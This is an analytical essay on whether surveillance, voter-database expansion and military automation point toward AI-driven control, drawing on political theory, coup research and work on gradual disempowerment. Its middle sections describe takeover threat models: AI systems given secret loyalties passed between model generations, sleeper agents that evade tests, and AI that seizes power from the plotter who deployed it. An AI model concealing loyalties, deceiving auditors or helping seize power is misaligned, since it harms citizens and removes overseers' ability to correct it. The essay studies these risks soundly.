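# Do trends in surveillance, state power and military automation point to AI-driven control?

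## What the question asks and how evidence could answer it

Governments in many countries use artificial intelligence (AI) to identify and track people, link their records on citizens, and automate parts of warfare. Democracy has also weakened in much of the world over roughly the past decade, often through democratic backsliding, in which officeholders erode the elections, courts, media and other checks that could restrain or remove them. Researchers disagree about how these trends are related and where they lead.

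Answers to the question fall into three groups. On the *ordinary-politics reading*, the trends have familiar political causes, and AI is another tool that governments use and can lose control of or give up. On the *rule-through-AI reading*, the trends are early steps towards a few people holding power through AI, with little need for cooperation from soldiers, officials or taxpayers. On the *AI-in-control reading*, they are early steps towards AI systems replacing people in deciding what states do.

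### Developments that fit all three readings

Britain's use of live facial recognition is an example from surveillance. The technology compares faces on camera with images on a watchlist and raises an alert when two seem to match. The UK Home Office's *IE Facial Recognition Policy Document V1.0* provided for a time-limited trial at a port in late 2025 ("IE" is Immigration Enforcement, part of the ministry). In the next version, *IE Facial Recognition Policy V2.0*, the trial had become a programme of deployments at "a specified UK port or ports". In November 2026, The Guardian reported that government documents included plans for "general immigration enforcement" at transport hubs and public events. According to IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026), the ministry confirmed that it was considering further trials.

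A student of British politics will see a home secretary who wants more deportations and a camera system that may help her get them. Someone worried about people ruling through AI will see equipment that could later find anyone on any list, with few officers and no informers. Someone asking whether AI itself is in control will notice that the software at the port picks out a face first and the officer then acts on that match.

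The American example of state power is the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements system, or SAVE, which began as a way to check whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security expanded it so that states could check their voter rolls against it. Lower courts blocked the expansion over privacy and accuracy, but the Supreme Court let it go ahead in September 2026, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court revives expansion of federal voter database* (2026). At least 25 states have joined and SAVE has checked 67 million registrations, according to UA.News' *US Supreme Court allows states to use SAVE database*, which relays France 24. In Travis County, Texas, SAVE flagged 97 people as noncitizens, but at least a tenth of them, and possibly a fifth, were citizens.

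Quarrels over who may vote are much older than computers, and this one runs between a president, the states and the courts. But a central list could also let a small group in the capital strike opponents off the rolls without asking the local officials who used to keep them. Or suppose that those officials simply accept every flag. Then a matching program with out-of-date records has settled who votes, and nobody in particular decided that it should. (Looking a name up in immigration records takes no machine learning, so AI is at most a later addition to this case.)

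Military automation is harder to tie to one event. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026) lists surveillance, targeting and autonomous operations among AI's current uses in war. Some of this software is for decision support, which means it proposes a target and a person makes the formal decision. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. On the ordinary-politics reading, armies are automating because they have long bought technology that helps them strike before the enemy does. Automation could also suit a dictator, because an army with fewer soldiers has fewer people who might refuse to fire on their fellow citizens. On the third reading, if proposals arrive faster than anyone can check them, the officer's approval stops mattering, and eventually the minister's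 does too.

### Who argues for what

Researchers who study democratic backsliding explain it mostly through parties, voters and institutions. When the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an international affairs think tank, previewed the year's tests of democracy, it named elections in Uganda, Bangladesh, Colombia, Brazil, Israel and the United States. The timing of the decline gives this approach some support. The computer scientist Tina Eliassi-Rad, in a 2025 talk on AI and democracy (in Communications of the ACM's *AI Risks for Democracy, the Economy, and Civil Rights*), described a ten-year worldwide decline in civil liberties, the functioning of government, elections and pluralism. That decline began well before the current generation of AI models, so they cannot have started it, though older digital tools could have contributed to it.

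*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the fullest account of AI's place in such a picture. The paper also counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. Narayanan and Kapoor offer the phrase as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a piece of advice. They argue that AI is a tool people can and should keep control of, and that doing so requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. They reject technological determinism, the idea that a technology's nature determines how it affects society.

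Much of the argument depends on delay. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) describes a long causal chain between a gain in what AI can do and any effect on society. Developers have to turn a model into a product, users have to learn to work with it, and then organisations and laws have to change, which often takes collective action. Each stage can move only so fast. The paper's example of how slow the last stage can be is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology. Since harm and benefit both arrive with deployment, people get many chances to intervene. A better model does not remove the obstacles, because they lie outside the model.

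Applied to governments, this view implies that ministries will adopt AI slowly and unevenly, and that courts, legislatures and budget offices will have several chances to stop them. Narayanan and Kapoor still count democratic backsliding, mass surveillance and support for authoritarian rule among the risks of normal AI, and they think these risks matter more, relative to catastrophic ones, if their general view is right.

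But the delays protect people only where someone enforces them. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan grant that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. A government bent on repression seems to fall between an attacker and an ordinary organisation, because it is as slow as other large organisations but can waive rules that would delay them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply by oliviahelens, argues that AI may be very different from normal technology and that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That appeal does not make the essay wrong. A better reason for caution is that one of the rival accounts also describes slow change, so slowness cannot rule that account out.

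The rule-through-AI reading draws mainly on Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which defines the danger as a seizure of power by a very small group, perhaps one person, that relies on AI for work that once needed many people. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and AI that did those jobs and obeyed a single leader would end that dependence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the same concern about automated armies, and adds that existing autocracies could become more stable and liberal democracies could turn authoritarian. Forethought states that the risk depends on AI far more advanced than the systems of early 2025. The argument therefore gives a reason to fear that today's cameras and databases are first steps, but doesn't show that they are.

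*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes the third possibility, in which people lose influence over states, economies and culture as AI takes over the roles that gave them influence. This could happen without any AI system plotting it. Firms, ministries and armies hand more work to AI because their rivals do, and states come to depend less on the people they govern. Elections might continue while politicians increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them. Unlike a coup, this process could end with nobody in charge, not even the highest officeholders.

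### Where a trend came from and where it goes

The explanation for a trend can change over time. A government may install cameras to keep an election promise on immigration and find, ten years later, that it has let go all the staff who could do the work without them. It then keeps the system because it depends on AI, although AI had little to do with the decision to install it. Forethought describes another possible shift, in which people stage a coup with AI systems that only appear loyal, and rule until those systems take power for themselves.

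What caused a trend is therefore a separate question from what it leads to. Motives, party programmes and dates are evidence about the cause. The outcome depends on whether people can still undo the arrangement, and even a complete explanation of the cause might leave the outcome unknown.

Calling these trends an "early stage" belongs to the second question because it is a claim about what comes next. Resemblance to the start of a bad outcome does not establish that claim, since different outcomes can begin in similar ways. British facial recognition has gone from a trial at a port to plans for transport hubs, which does look like an early stage. But Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed back doors into private messages and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer, and that court rulings and executive action later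 rolled the restrictions back. They also recall that dynamite attacks prompted an expansion of government surveillance by the FBI, which the country accepted. AI played no part in either case, which shows that state power over a technology can grow, and can last, through ordinary politics.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) states that evidence for one step of a pathway does not automatically support the whole pathway. In its account of permanent disempowerment, authority first passes to AI, then people lose any meaningful say, and then they lose every realistic means of getting it back. If the first step were proven and each of the other two had an even chance once the step before it had happened, the chance of permanent disempowerment would still be only one in four. The paper also notes that people can delegate authority to AI while keeping the right to decide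 and the means to replace the system.

### How much an observation is worth

The likelihood ratio measures how far an observation should move someone between two readings. It is the probability of the observation if the first reading is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. A person's new odds on the first reading against the second should be their earlier odds multiplied by this ratio.

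In an invented example, a government buys facial recognition with probability 0.95 under rule through AI and 0.90 under ordinary politics. The ratio of these probabilities is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. Someone who gives rule through AI a 20% chance and ordinary politics 80% starts from odds of 0.25 to 1. The purchase raises those odds to 0.25 × 1.06, or about 0.26 to 1, which is a probability of about 21%. Although the purchase fits rule through AI, it is almost useless as evidence for it because it is nearly as likely under ordinary politics.

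A decision *not* to buy would change the belief more. Its probabilities are 0.05 and 0.10, a ratio of one half, so the belief would fall from 20% to 11%.

Governments buy from the same firms and copy their neighbours, so their purchases are not independent evidence, and a fiftieth contract adds very little to the first forty-nine. If the purchases were independent, twenty-six of them, each with a ratio of 1.06, would raise the belief to just over 50%. Purchases also can't distinguish between the two AI readings, since a state on its way to AI control would presumably buy the cameras as well.

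The arithmetic works only if the readings exclude each other, so here they have to be claims about where a trend leads. As claims about causes, they can all be partly true. Also, nobody measured the 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such figures, and *At a glance*, the list of their main essays, includes one from 2024 on why probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. Their objection applies more to the starting belief than to the ratio. A ratio near one changes any starting belief very little, and we can tell that it is near one if we judge that most governments would buy the cameras anyway.

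### The people a government still needs

Evidence about whose cooperation a government still needs, and whether those people can refuse, would probably answer the question better than records of what the government buys.

The British government needs more people for immigration enforcement than before. IBTimes UK reports that the home secretary is doubling the enforcement budget and increasing the workforce by 60%. Home Office records of facial recognition trials at the port of Holyhead, in Wales, list 10,264 observed faces and two alerts, so the cameras have hardly begun to replace staff. Outsiders have less influence over the plan. A public consultation drew 13,845 submissions, and many respondents wanted facial recognition to be exceptional rather than routine, according to Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality*. The government formally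 agreed, while preparing to use the cameras for breaches that are not crimes.

The American case includes more refusals. Apart from the states' own use of SAVE, the Department of Justice has sued 30 states and the District of Columbia for their unredacted voter rolls. ProPublica's *Devoid of Any Factual Basis* counted 26 final rulings and found that judges had thrown out the vast majority of the cases. Republican presidents had appointed 12 of the 26 judges, including eight appointed by Trump. In October 2026 a federal judge struck down the department's entire effort to collect the rolls and run them through SAVE, according to Talking Points Memo's *Federal Judge Finally Invalidates DOJ’s Nationwide Voter Roll Crusade* (2026). Eighteen states had nevertheless handed over their data.

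A person can be formally necessary to a decision but have almost no power to refuse, like an analyst who must approve a target within seconds. Under ordinary politics, a government continues to need many people who can refuse, while under rule through AI it needs few. The question for AI control is whether even a president or a general could overrule the systems and still govern.

Democracies need the same scrutiny as dictatorships. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) finds authoritarian practices in both, and argues that AI has greatly cut the cost and labour of surveillance. The central worry in the online essay *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* is that AI will shift the balance between citizens and the people who have power over them.

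Different kinds of evidence can answer different parts of this question. Theory can explain why rulers need people and what would have to change before they no longer did. Comparisons across countries can show whether AI surveillance and democratic decline go together, but seldom which came first. Statistical studies of single countries or cities get closer to cause and effect, but cover only one place and period. Case studies, including those from recent wars, show who checked a machine's output and who approved it without checking, but researchers tend to pick cases that have already gone wrong. Contracts, court rulings and treaty drafts show who is allowed, on paper, to refuse. Experiments test whether AI models and the people who use them would actually refuse, but in settings much simpler than a ministry or a battlefield.

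## Why rulers need people, and how AI could change that

Political scientists asked whose cooperation rulers need long before anyone proposed replacing soldiers with software. Both AI readings build on their answers, since AI could do little to free rulers from dependence on soldiers, officials and taxpayers unless that dependence was substantial to begin with.

### Taxpayers and officials

The historical sociologist Charles Tilly argues in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985) that war made European rulers depend on their people and produced modern states that nobody had set out to create. In his account, rulers needed money to fight off their competitors. They could raise some quickly by conquest, selling what they owned or robbing the rich, but in the long run they needed lenders and regular taxes. People resisted, which forced rulers to offer protection and accept limits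 on their own power.

Tilly compares such rulers to racketeers, who create a danger and then charge for protection against it. In an example he borrows from the economic historian Frederic Lane, a prince collects 75 million pounds in taxes to hold off enemies and keep his subjects in line, spends 50 million doing so, and keeps the remaining 25 million as tribute. If machines could do the same job for 20 million, the tribute would rise to 55 million without any change in taxes, and his subjects would find it harder to resist the next tax increase.

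No monarch could govern anything larger than a small city-state by force alone, or afford enough staff to reach every subject. Kings therefore ruled through local magnates and needed their troops to fight wars, but the magnates could side with a rebellion and use those troops against the king. In England, the Tudors broke up the lords' private armies and razed their fortresses, and Richelieu began similar work in France in the 1620s. Later governments relied less on magnates because they placed their own officials and police in the localities, but this required a great many clerks and constables.

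Tilly admits that his essay offers "no evidence worthy of the name", and it covers only a few centuries of European history. Oil states provide a partial test of his argument. Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani wrote in 1987 about *rentier states*, which live mainly on outside income such as oil revenue rather than on their own people's work. In Kulveit and colleagues' summary, people who pay no tax take less part in politics, and the government can hand out money to keep the elite and the army loyal. Forethought makes the same comparison, arguing that a government that lives on taxes from AI companies may lose its economic reason to care whether citizens prosper.

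### The army that can remove its ruler

A ruler who can pay soldiers still can't be sure what they will do. In *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators*, Svolik (2012) asked why some armies stood by their dictators during the Arab uprisings of 2011 and others did not. Police and security agencies handle everyday repression, but they have too few people to stop a crowd of several tens of thousands. For that a dictator needs the army, and whatever enables the army to crush the crowd also enables it to remove him. Svolik calls this a moral hazard, the economists' term for the problem of relying on someone to handle a risk when you cannot fully control what they do.

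Tunisia's president Habib Bourguiba and his successor, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, chose to keep the army small, poorly equipped and out of politics. When soldiers tried to take part in a ruling-party congress in 1979, Bourguiba refused to attend and dismissed his defence minister. The arrangement held for decades. Then protests overwhelmed the police, the army's chief of staff defied an order to reinforce them, and Ben Ali fled in January 2011. Syria's rulers relied on their army far more. They favoured Alawites, members of their own minority sect, for the key security posts, which gave officers who expected to fall with the regime a strong reason to fight for it.

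In the model in Svolik's *Contracting on Violence* (2013), a dictator who faces little threat from the masses can keep the army weak, and one who faces an overwhelming threat gives the army whatever it demands. Between these extremes the two sides bargain. Officers threaten to intervene, the government tests whether they mean it, and sometimes one side pushes too far. The model implies that military intervention is most likely at intermediate levels of mass threat, and Svolik reports that data from a large number of cases support this. Elected leaders also risk military intervention. Pakistan's prime minister Nawaz Sharif forced out an army chief in 1998 after the general proposed a permanent role for the army in security policy. A year later Sharif tried to dismiss the next chief, Pervez Musharraf, and the army deposed Sharif.

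Soldiers are a common danger to dictators. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) cite a count of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008. About two-thirds of these changes broke official rules or established conventions, and almost half involved the military. Secret police, who prevent opponents from organising, pose a related problem. *Preventive Repression (2018)* models two ways they can take advantage of the ruler who employs them, by gaining political influence and through corruption.

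David Hume made this point in 1741. He wrote that a despot might drive his subjects like animals, but had to lead his guards by persuading them. An automated army that reliably obeyed the ruler would remove that need too. The ruler could use it to confront a crowd without having to grant it a bigger budget or a seat in the cabinet in return.

### How small a ruling coalition can get

Selectorate theory treats the number of people a ruler needs as a variable. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The *selectorate* is everyone with at least a nominal say in who leads. The *winning coalition* is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader must keep to stay in office. This coalition may be a few hundred officers and party bosses in a dictatorship, or a large share of the voters in a democracy.

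A leader with 100 million dollars to spend on staying in power could give 1,000 supporters 100,000 dollars each, which would buy a lot of loyalty. Split among ten million supporters, the same money comes to ten dollars each, so the leader would do better to build roads and hospitals that all of them can use. In this theory, democracies provide more public goods because their leaders depend on too many people to bribe, regardless of the leaders' morals.

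The size of the coalition also affects how readily supporters defect. Someone who helps a challenger into office cannot be sure of a place in the new coalition. If the challenger needs 1,000 supporters and picks them at random from a selectorate of a million, the chance of a place is one in a thousand, compared with one in two if the challenger needs half the selectorate. Supporters in the smaller coalition therefore risk much more by switching sides.

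If AI did the work of officers and officials, the winning coalition could shrink, and the theory would then predict richer insiders and worse public services. But its prediction that insiders will stay loyal assumes that a new leader can easily find other supporters, which might not be true of the people who build and maintain the AI. If only three engineers knew how to change the army's software, they would be hard to replace and so would have a great deal of leverage over the ruler, as soldiers do in Svolik's account.

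The statistical support for selectorate theory is disputed as well. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that its main results rested on a faulty way of controlling for democracy. The political scientists who developed the theory ran new tests and defended it. The argument about AI depends only on the weaker claim that leaders attend to the people they cannot do without.

### Loyal workforces, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

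The Forethought report "AI-Enabled Coups", by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could make it easier to seize power. It concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion, hacking and public administration, and that can run robots in place of soldiers and manual workers.

The most direct mechanism is for a leader to replace people with an AI workforce that openly obeys him. In the report's military example, tension with a rival power is rising, and the army hurriedly buys robots to replace soldiers. The head of state insists that they obey him, since he is commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, so in some situations the robots will carry out an illegal order.

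This might not require breaking the law beforehand. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said that the US Constitution is clearly meant to limit a president's control of the military, but that he could not be confident its text would rule out a robot army loyal to the president.

A coup could also succeed with only part of the army automated. Davidson relies here on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which explains coups by what soldiers expect to happen. Soldiers don't want to fight each other, so they join whichever side they think will win. The plotters seize radio stations and announce that the army already supports them, and if nobody contradicts them, it soon does. A small part of the army can therefore defeat a much larger part that dislikes the coup but doesn't know how large it is. Davidson told AXRP that if 10% of military AI systems were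 loyal to a plotter and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis, the 10% would be enough.

This mechanism requires machines that can guard buildings, patrol streets and disperse crowds without soldiers, and an army willing to deploy them widely. Some armies have automated particular tasks, but no existing robot can do a soldier's whole job. The civilian version requires less. Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully, and Forethought points out that cheap AI labour would let a leader do so, perhaps only against opponents. Much of this work is paperwork, such as searching tax returns or drafting charges, so the civilian version would probably arrive well before the robot army.

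The second mechanism is hidden loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve the institution that uses it but secretly serves someone else. Forethought considers the head of a leading AI company the person most likely to arrange this. In this scenario, he replaces his researchers with AI systems that obey him, then orders those systems to build secret loyalty into the next generation, which passes it on to the one after that. Years later, the army buys weapons designed by such systems. Testing at the time of purchase may be too late, because the systems have had time to prepare for it.

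That plan needs AI that can carry out AI research with little human involvement, and a loyalty that outside auditors cannot detect. Neither existed when the report came out in April 2025. Researchers had trained "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. But according to the report, such deception was basic and easy to discover, and planting it took so much technical work that colleagues would probably notice. People still direct AI research, although AI does a growing share of it.

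Davidson added two difficulties in the AXRP interview. First, if a company keeps copies of an old model, someone may invent a test five years later that exposes the model's secret loyalty. Second, an automated army would consist of hundreds of different systems running different equipment. A single model would have to keep all of them under one person's secret control while contractors and military security staff checked the designs. Davidson thought this might be impossible.

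In the remaining mechanism, a few people have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's. They could use it to plan political strategy, hack other people's weapons, or run automated factories that build a private force. The plotters would need a large technical lead and a way to keep others from using the best systems, but the army would not need to be automated. In 2025, many employees of AI companies could use the latest models with few safeguards, while the public received restricted versions some months later. Forethought expects access to narrow, partly for good reasons, since a model that can attack power stations should not be sold to the general public. Its report proposes sharing dangerous capabilities with several trusted bodies so that no single group has exclusive access.

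AI has progressed further in some of these skills than in others. Davidson told AXRP that AI's progress in persuasion had surprised him, recalling from memory an experiment on a Reddit forum in which AI comments ranked close to the top of human ones. He expected strategic planning to come later, because political results are slow and hard to trace to one decision, which leaves little to train on. Forethought's report treats the missing skills as possibly close, noting that in 2025 many researchers and industry leaders found it plausible that AI would surpass human experts within five or ten years.

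### Control by nobody in particular

Unlike the three mechanisms above, the argument of Kulveit and colleagues doesn't require anyone to want power. They hold that states serve their people tolerably well mainly because they depend on people to function. They examine this dependence in taxes, the security forces and the law.

A state funded by taxes on workers' incomes has a reason to educate workers and keep them healthy. If AI did most of the work, most revenue would come from AI profits, and that reason would fade. The state could tax those profits and share the money out, but citizens would then depend on payments from a government that no longer needed anything from them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden: people who had lost their economic power would have to rely entirely on their political power, which would also be weakening.

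A government that relies on human soldiers and police cannot treat the groups it recruits from too badly, and individual officers can refuse its orders. Automation would weaken both checks. It could also make protest less effective if the state learned to predict unrest and stop it early, though it is very uncertain whether the state could do this.

Law depends on people because officials and judges use discretion when they apply written rules. AI could come to draft statutes, interpret them and decide cases. The rules might then become so complicated that citizens would need their own AI systems to deal with the state, and any human reviewing a decision would need AI to understand it.

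Governments would do all this for ordinary reasons. AI makes administration cheaper, takes no bribes and, if people succeed in controlling it, builds no power base of its own. Most importantly, other states are automating, and a country that falls behind may be unable to defend itself against them. For example, a president might want to slow down her country's automated air defences because she no longer understands them. Her advisers' AI forecasts, which may well be right, show that a neighbour's system reacts in seconds and that any delay would invite an attack. She leaves the system running, and the neighbour's president does the same for the same reason. Neither can now decide otherwise without great danger to their country, even though neither has lost power to the other or to a plotter.

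Such a state might look well run for a long time. In the milder form of disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues expect less crime, less petty corruption and better public services, while citizens' influence gradually fades. In the extreme form, people lose basic freedoms because nothing depends on their having them anymore.

Pensioners are a problem for this argument. They pay less tax on earnings than workers do, and no army wants them, yet governments in rich democracies court them because they vote. Formal rights can evidently protect people whose labour the state doesn't need. The best reply Kulveit and colleagues could make is that votes count only while somebody enforces the result. If a president loses an election and refuses to leave, officials have to stop taking his orders and soldiers have to stay in barracks. Pensioners are safe partly because these officials and soldiers can refuse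 to keep him in power. If AI replaced them, the right to vote would depend on how someone had programmed the AI.

### Whether dependence ends or only moves

AI systems run on specialised chips in large data centres, which need electricity, repairs and engineers. A ruler who replaced his soldiers with AI would still need the people who supply and maintain these systems, some of them abroad. Similarly, European kings who replaced magnates with officials came to depend on those officials. In a more recent case, Svolik notes that 1,200 troops from Saudi Arabia saved Bahrain's monarchy from mass protests in 2011, which left the king indebted to his neighbour.

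Forethought replies that the same technology would eventually replace the engineers. It envisions AI that does physical as well as mental work, so robots could build and maintain the machines. Its report cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot cost about 18 dollars an hour to run, and that large-scale production might bring this below one dollar. The report also says that robots still need considerable technical progress before they can match people at all tasks. Until then, the objection holds, and a ruler has to keep some technicians content.

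How quickly someone's refusal takes effect matters as much as whether the ruler needs them. Tunisia's army chief could end a presidency within days. If a foreign supplier stops selling chips, the existing ones will probably keep running for years, and a ruler can do a lot in that time. An engineer at a power station could act faster, but may not know what the electricity is used for. A ruler who came to depend on suppliers instead of soldiers would therefore face a weaker check on their power, even if some check remained.

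The evidence behind the comparison with oil is also disputed. A 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no sign that growing reliance on oil and minerals made them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross re-examined the data in 2014 and concluded that oil had hindered moves to democracy since about 1980, after many governments had taken over their oil industries from foreign companies. In a 2015 review, Ross judged that oil tends to make existing dictatorships last longer, which is a narrower claim than that oil turns democracies into dictatorships.

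If Andersen and Ross are right about the timing, oil money strengthens rulers once the state controls it. AI profits now go mostly to private companies, so a government that taxes those profits has to bargain with a few very rich firms. It might become more dependent on them and less accountable to voters. Oil states also kept their soldiers and clerks, so their history is relevant only to the claim about taxes. Kulveit and colleagues describe something no country has tried, a state that stops needing taxpayers, soldiers and officials at around the same time.

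### Rivals with AI of their own

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, asked why other people would not use powerful AI to stop a coup. Opposition parties, courts and rival companies could all have good systems. Davidson answered that having good AI advice does not give them authority or control of hardware. If the government owns the robots and chooses their software, nobody else can install a different program on them. An opponent's AI may write an excellent legal analysis, but it can't issue orders. And if the plotters have exclusive access to the best systems, their opponents' AI is worse.

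This reply works better once automation is complete than before. Davidson accepted that people who still work inside an institution can use their own AI tools to resist. He also agreed that someone in military procurement might be able to tamper with the software meant to guarantee loyalty to the president. Forethought itself recommends buying military AI from several independent developers and dividing control of it among many officers, which would keep a rival's systems inside the army.

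Spreading AI widely could lower the risk of a coup but speed up the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Competition among AI users protects people against a single plotter, because each user can check the others. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, however, competition also drives states and companies to automate. Agreements among states to slow down together would ease that pressure, but they would be hard to reach and would not protect people from a president with a loyal robot army at home.

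### When the ruler's AI is not loyal

A president who seized power with an AI that appeared loyal but had goals of its own would also be laying the groundwork for AI to take over, Davidson told AXRP. The president would already have removed the courts, officers and officials who might have stopped the AI.

Filan thought the danger might deter plotters. Someone who succeeds in giving an AI system a secret loyalty has learned that AI can hide its aims, and should wonder whether it is hiding others from him. Filan argued that even if the plotter were 95% sure it was not, the remaining one-in-twenty chance of handing the world to a machine would not be worth taking for the head of an AI company, who already has a comfortable life. Davidson was not convinced, because the company could train the system to pass other people's tests while keeping better tests for itself. He also expected hidden loyalties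 to become possible before AI could plan such deception unaided, since a large research effort would be helping with the first and nobody with the second. He conceded that a plotter would have to get his AI into the army faster than his competitors, and that fear of misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended, would make him more hesitant.

A ruler might lose power to a perfectly obedient system too. If AI writes every report he reads and suggests every option he considers, his orders may do little more than approve its suggestions. Dictators already have trouble getting honest information from frightened subordinates, so one might not notice much change. The president with the air defences is in the same position, although she came to power legally and never wanted to rule alone.

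### Conditions and present trends

These arguments describe a possible path to AI-driven control. Machines would have to replace the people who can now refuse to cooperate, including those who keep the machines running, unless the remaining technicians were too few or too slow to stop this. For a small group to rule through AI, the systems would also have to obey that group, while for AI itself to be in control, it would be enough that no human group could safely overrule it. The replacement would also have to go far enough before courts, officers or voters stopped it.

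None of the theories can show whether a particular government is on this path. The kings in Tilly's account already wanted to need their lords less, and Tunisia's presidents wanted to need their army less. Wanting to escape dependence is normal in politics, so we can learn little about AI from it. Formal models are even less help here, because they usually assume that leaders care mainly about staying in power. The British home secretary is buying cameras and also hiring many more immigration staff. A model of what rulers want can explain both decisions, but it can't predict whether her successors will still need the staff.

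## Why predicting dissent is harder than watching people

A ruler who could stop protests before they began would seldom need an army to face a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues think automation might make this possible, but they are very unsure. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that it won't, at least across a whole population. They accept that AI helps governments censor messages and identify suspects, but they doubt it can predict who will become an opponent before that person has done anything.

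### Where to set the threshold

Software that predicts dissent gives each person a risk score, and somebody has to decide how high a score must be before the police act. With a lower threshold, the police miss fewer opponents but go after more harmless people, the false positives. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this tradeoff the *autocrat's calibration dilemma*. Wrongful punishment breeds grievances, and everyone else learns that obedience doesn't keep them safe, while the opponents the police miss can go on organising.

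China now regulates such settings. Since March 2022 its internet regulator has required big platforms to register any recommendation system that could sway public opinion, and to update the entry when the system changes. Anastasopoulos and Lian also describe swings between strictness and leniency. Local officials, whom Beijing judges on stability, tighten controls at sensitive moments, anger builds, and Beijing abruptly loosens the controls. Their main example is the retreat from strict Covid rules, including health codes, after the protests of late 2022. Those rules were meant to track infection rather than dissent, so the example is better evidence of how the government handles anger at its mistakes than of how well it predicts protest.

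### A million people and a hundred opponents

The dilemma is worst when opponents are rare. Suppose a country has a million people, 100 of them opponents, and a system that correctly classifies 99% of opponents and 99% of harmless people. It flags 99 of the 100 opponents. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900 people, which is 9,999. The police receive 10,098 names, and only about 1% of them belong to opponents.

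The general formula for the share of flags that are correct is

(base rate × detection rate) / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate).

The base rate is the share of the population who are opponents, here 0.01%. A flag is strong evidence, since an opponent is 99 times as likely to receive one as a harmless person. But before a flag, the odds that a person is an opponent are 1 to 9,999, and multiplying them by 99 raises them only to 1 to 101.

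Anastasopoulos and Lian use an even rarer case, ten threats in a million people, and conclude that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic". They assume the 99% figure and give no measured error rate for a working system. Their conclusion depends heavily on that figure. The table shows how the results change when a system still catches 99 of the 100 opponents but wrongly flags fewer people.

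| False-positive rate | Opponents flagged | Harmless people flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 99 | 10 | 91% |

Once the false-positive rate falls to the base rate, about half the flags are correct, and the police have some 200 names and can look into every one. Someone would still have to choose a threshold, because some harmless people would score higher than some opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that better AI cannot remove that choice. But it could make the errors too few to trouble a ruler, so the arithmetic alone does not support their stronger claim that population-scale prediction will stay out of reach.

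Raising the system's threshold would not achieve this. It might cut the false flags to 100, but it might also catch only 40 opponents and miss the other 60. To do better, the system needs information that distinguishes opponents from everyone else, and some of that information may not exist yet. A man who joins a march next month because the police have beaten his cousin may currently have no plan to protest, so no record of his life so far would reveal one.

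Even a very accurate system would harm many people in a large country. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) reports that China had 1.05 billion internet users by 2023. If one in 10,000 were an opponent, a system with a false-positive rate of 0.01% would still flag about 105,000 people who weren't opponents. At a rate of 1%, it would flag about 10.5 million.

### People adapt

Anastasopoulos and Lian give two further reasons to expect accuracy to stay low, and these matter more to their argument than the arithmetic. The first is that people change their behaviour once they know what the state is looking for. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical pattern tends to break down when a government relies on it for control. People invent puns to get around keyword searches and leave their phones at home to avoid being tracked. In 2022, protesters in China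 held up blank sheets of paper, which had no text for a filter to detect. After such changes, a model trained on the old behaviour has to be retrained, and by the time it has been, people have changed their behaviour again.

Evasion creates problems for opponents too, though. A pun obscure enough to fool a censor may also be lost on a stranger who would have joined the protest. Someone who leaves her phone at home can't easily find her friends in a crowd, and if few other people go out without phones, not having one may look suspicious. So a system that misses many opponents can still slow them down. Anastasopoulos and Lian concede that governments usually have far more resources for this contest than dissidents do.

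### Frightened citizens and dishonest officials

Bad data also makes dissent hard to predict. Local officials hide incidents when leaders demand calm, and exaggerate threats to look loyal when leaders demand vigilance. Companies may overstate the reliability of the surveillance systems they sell. The software turns the bad data into precise-looking scores, which leaders may trust more than they would trust the officials.

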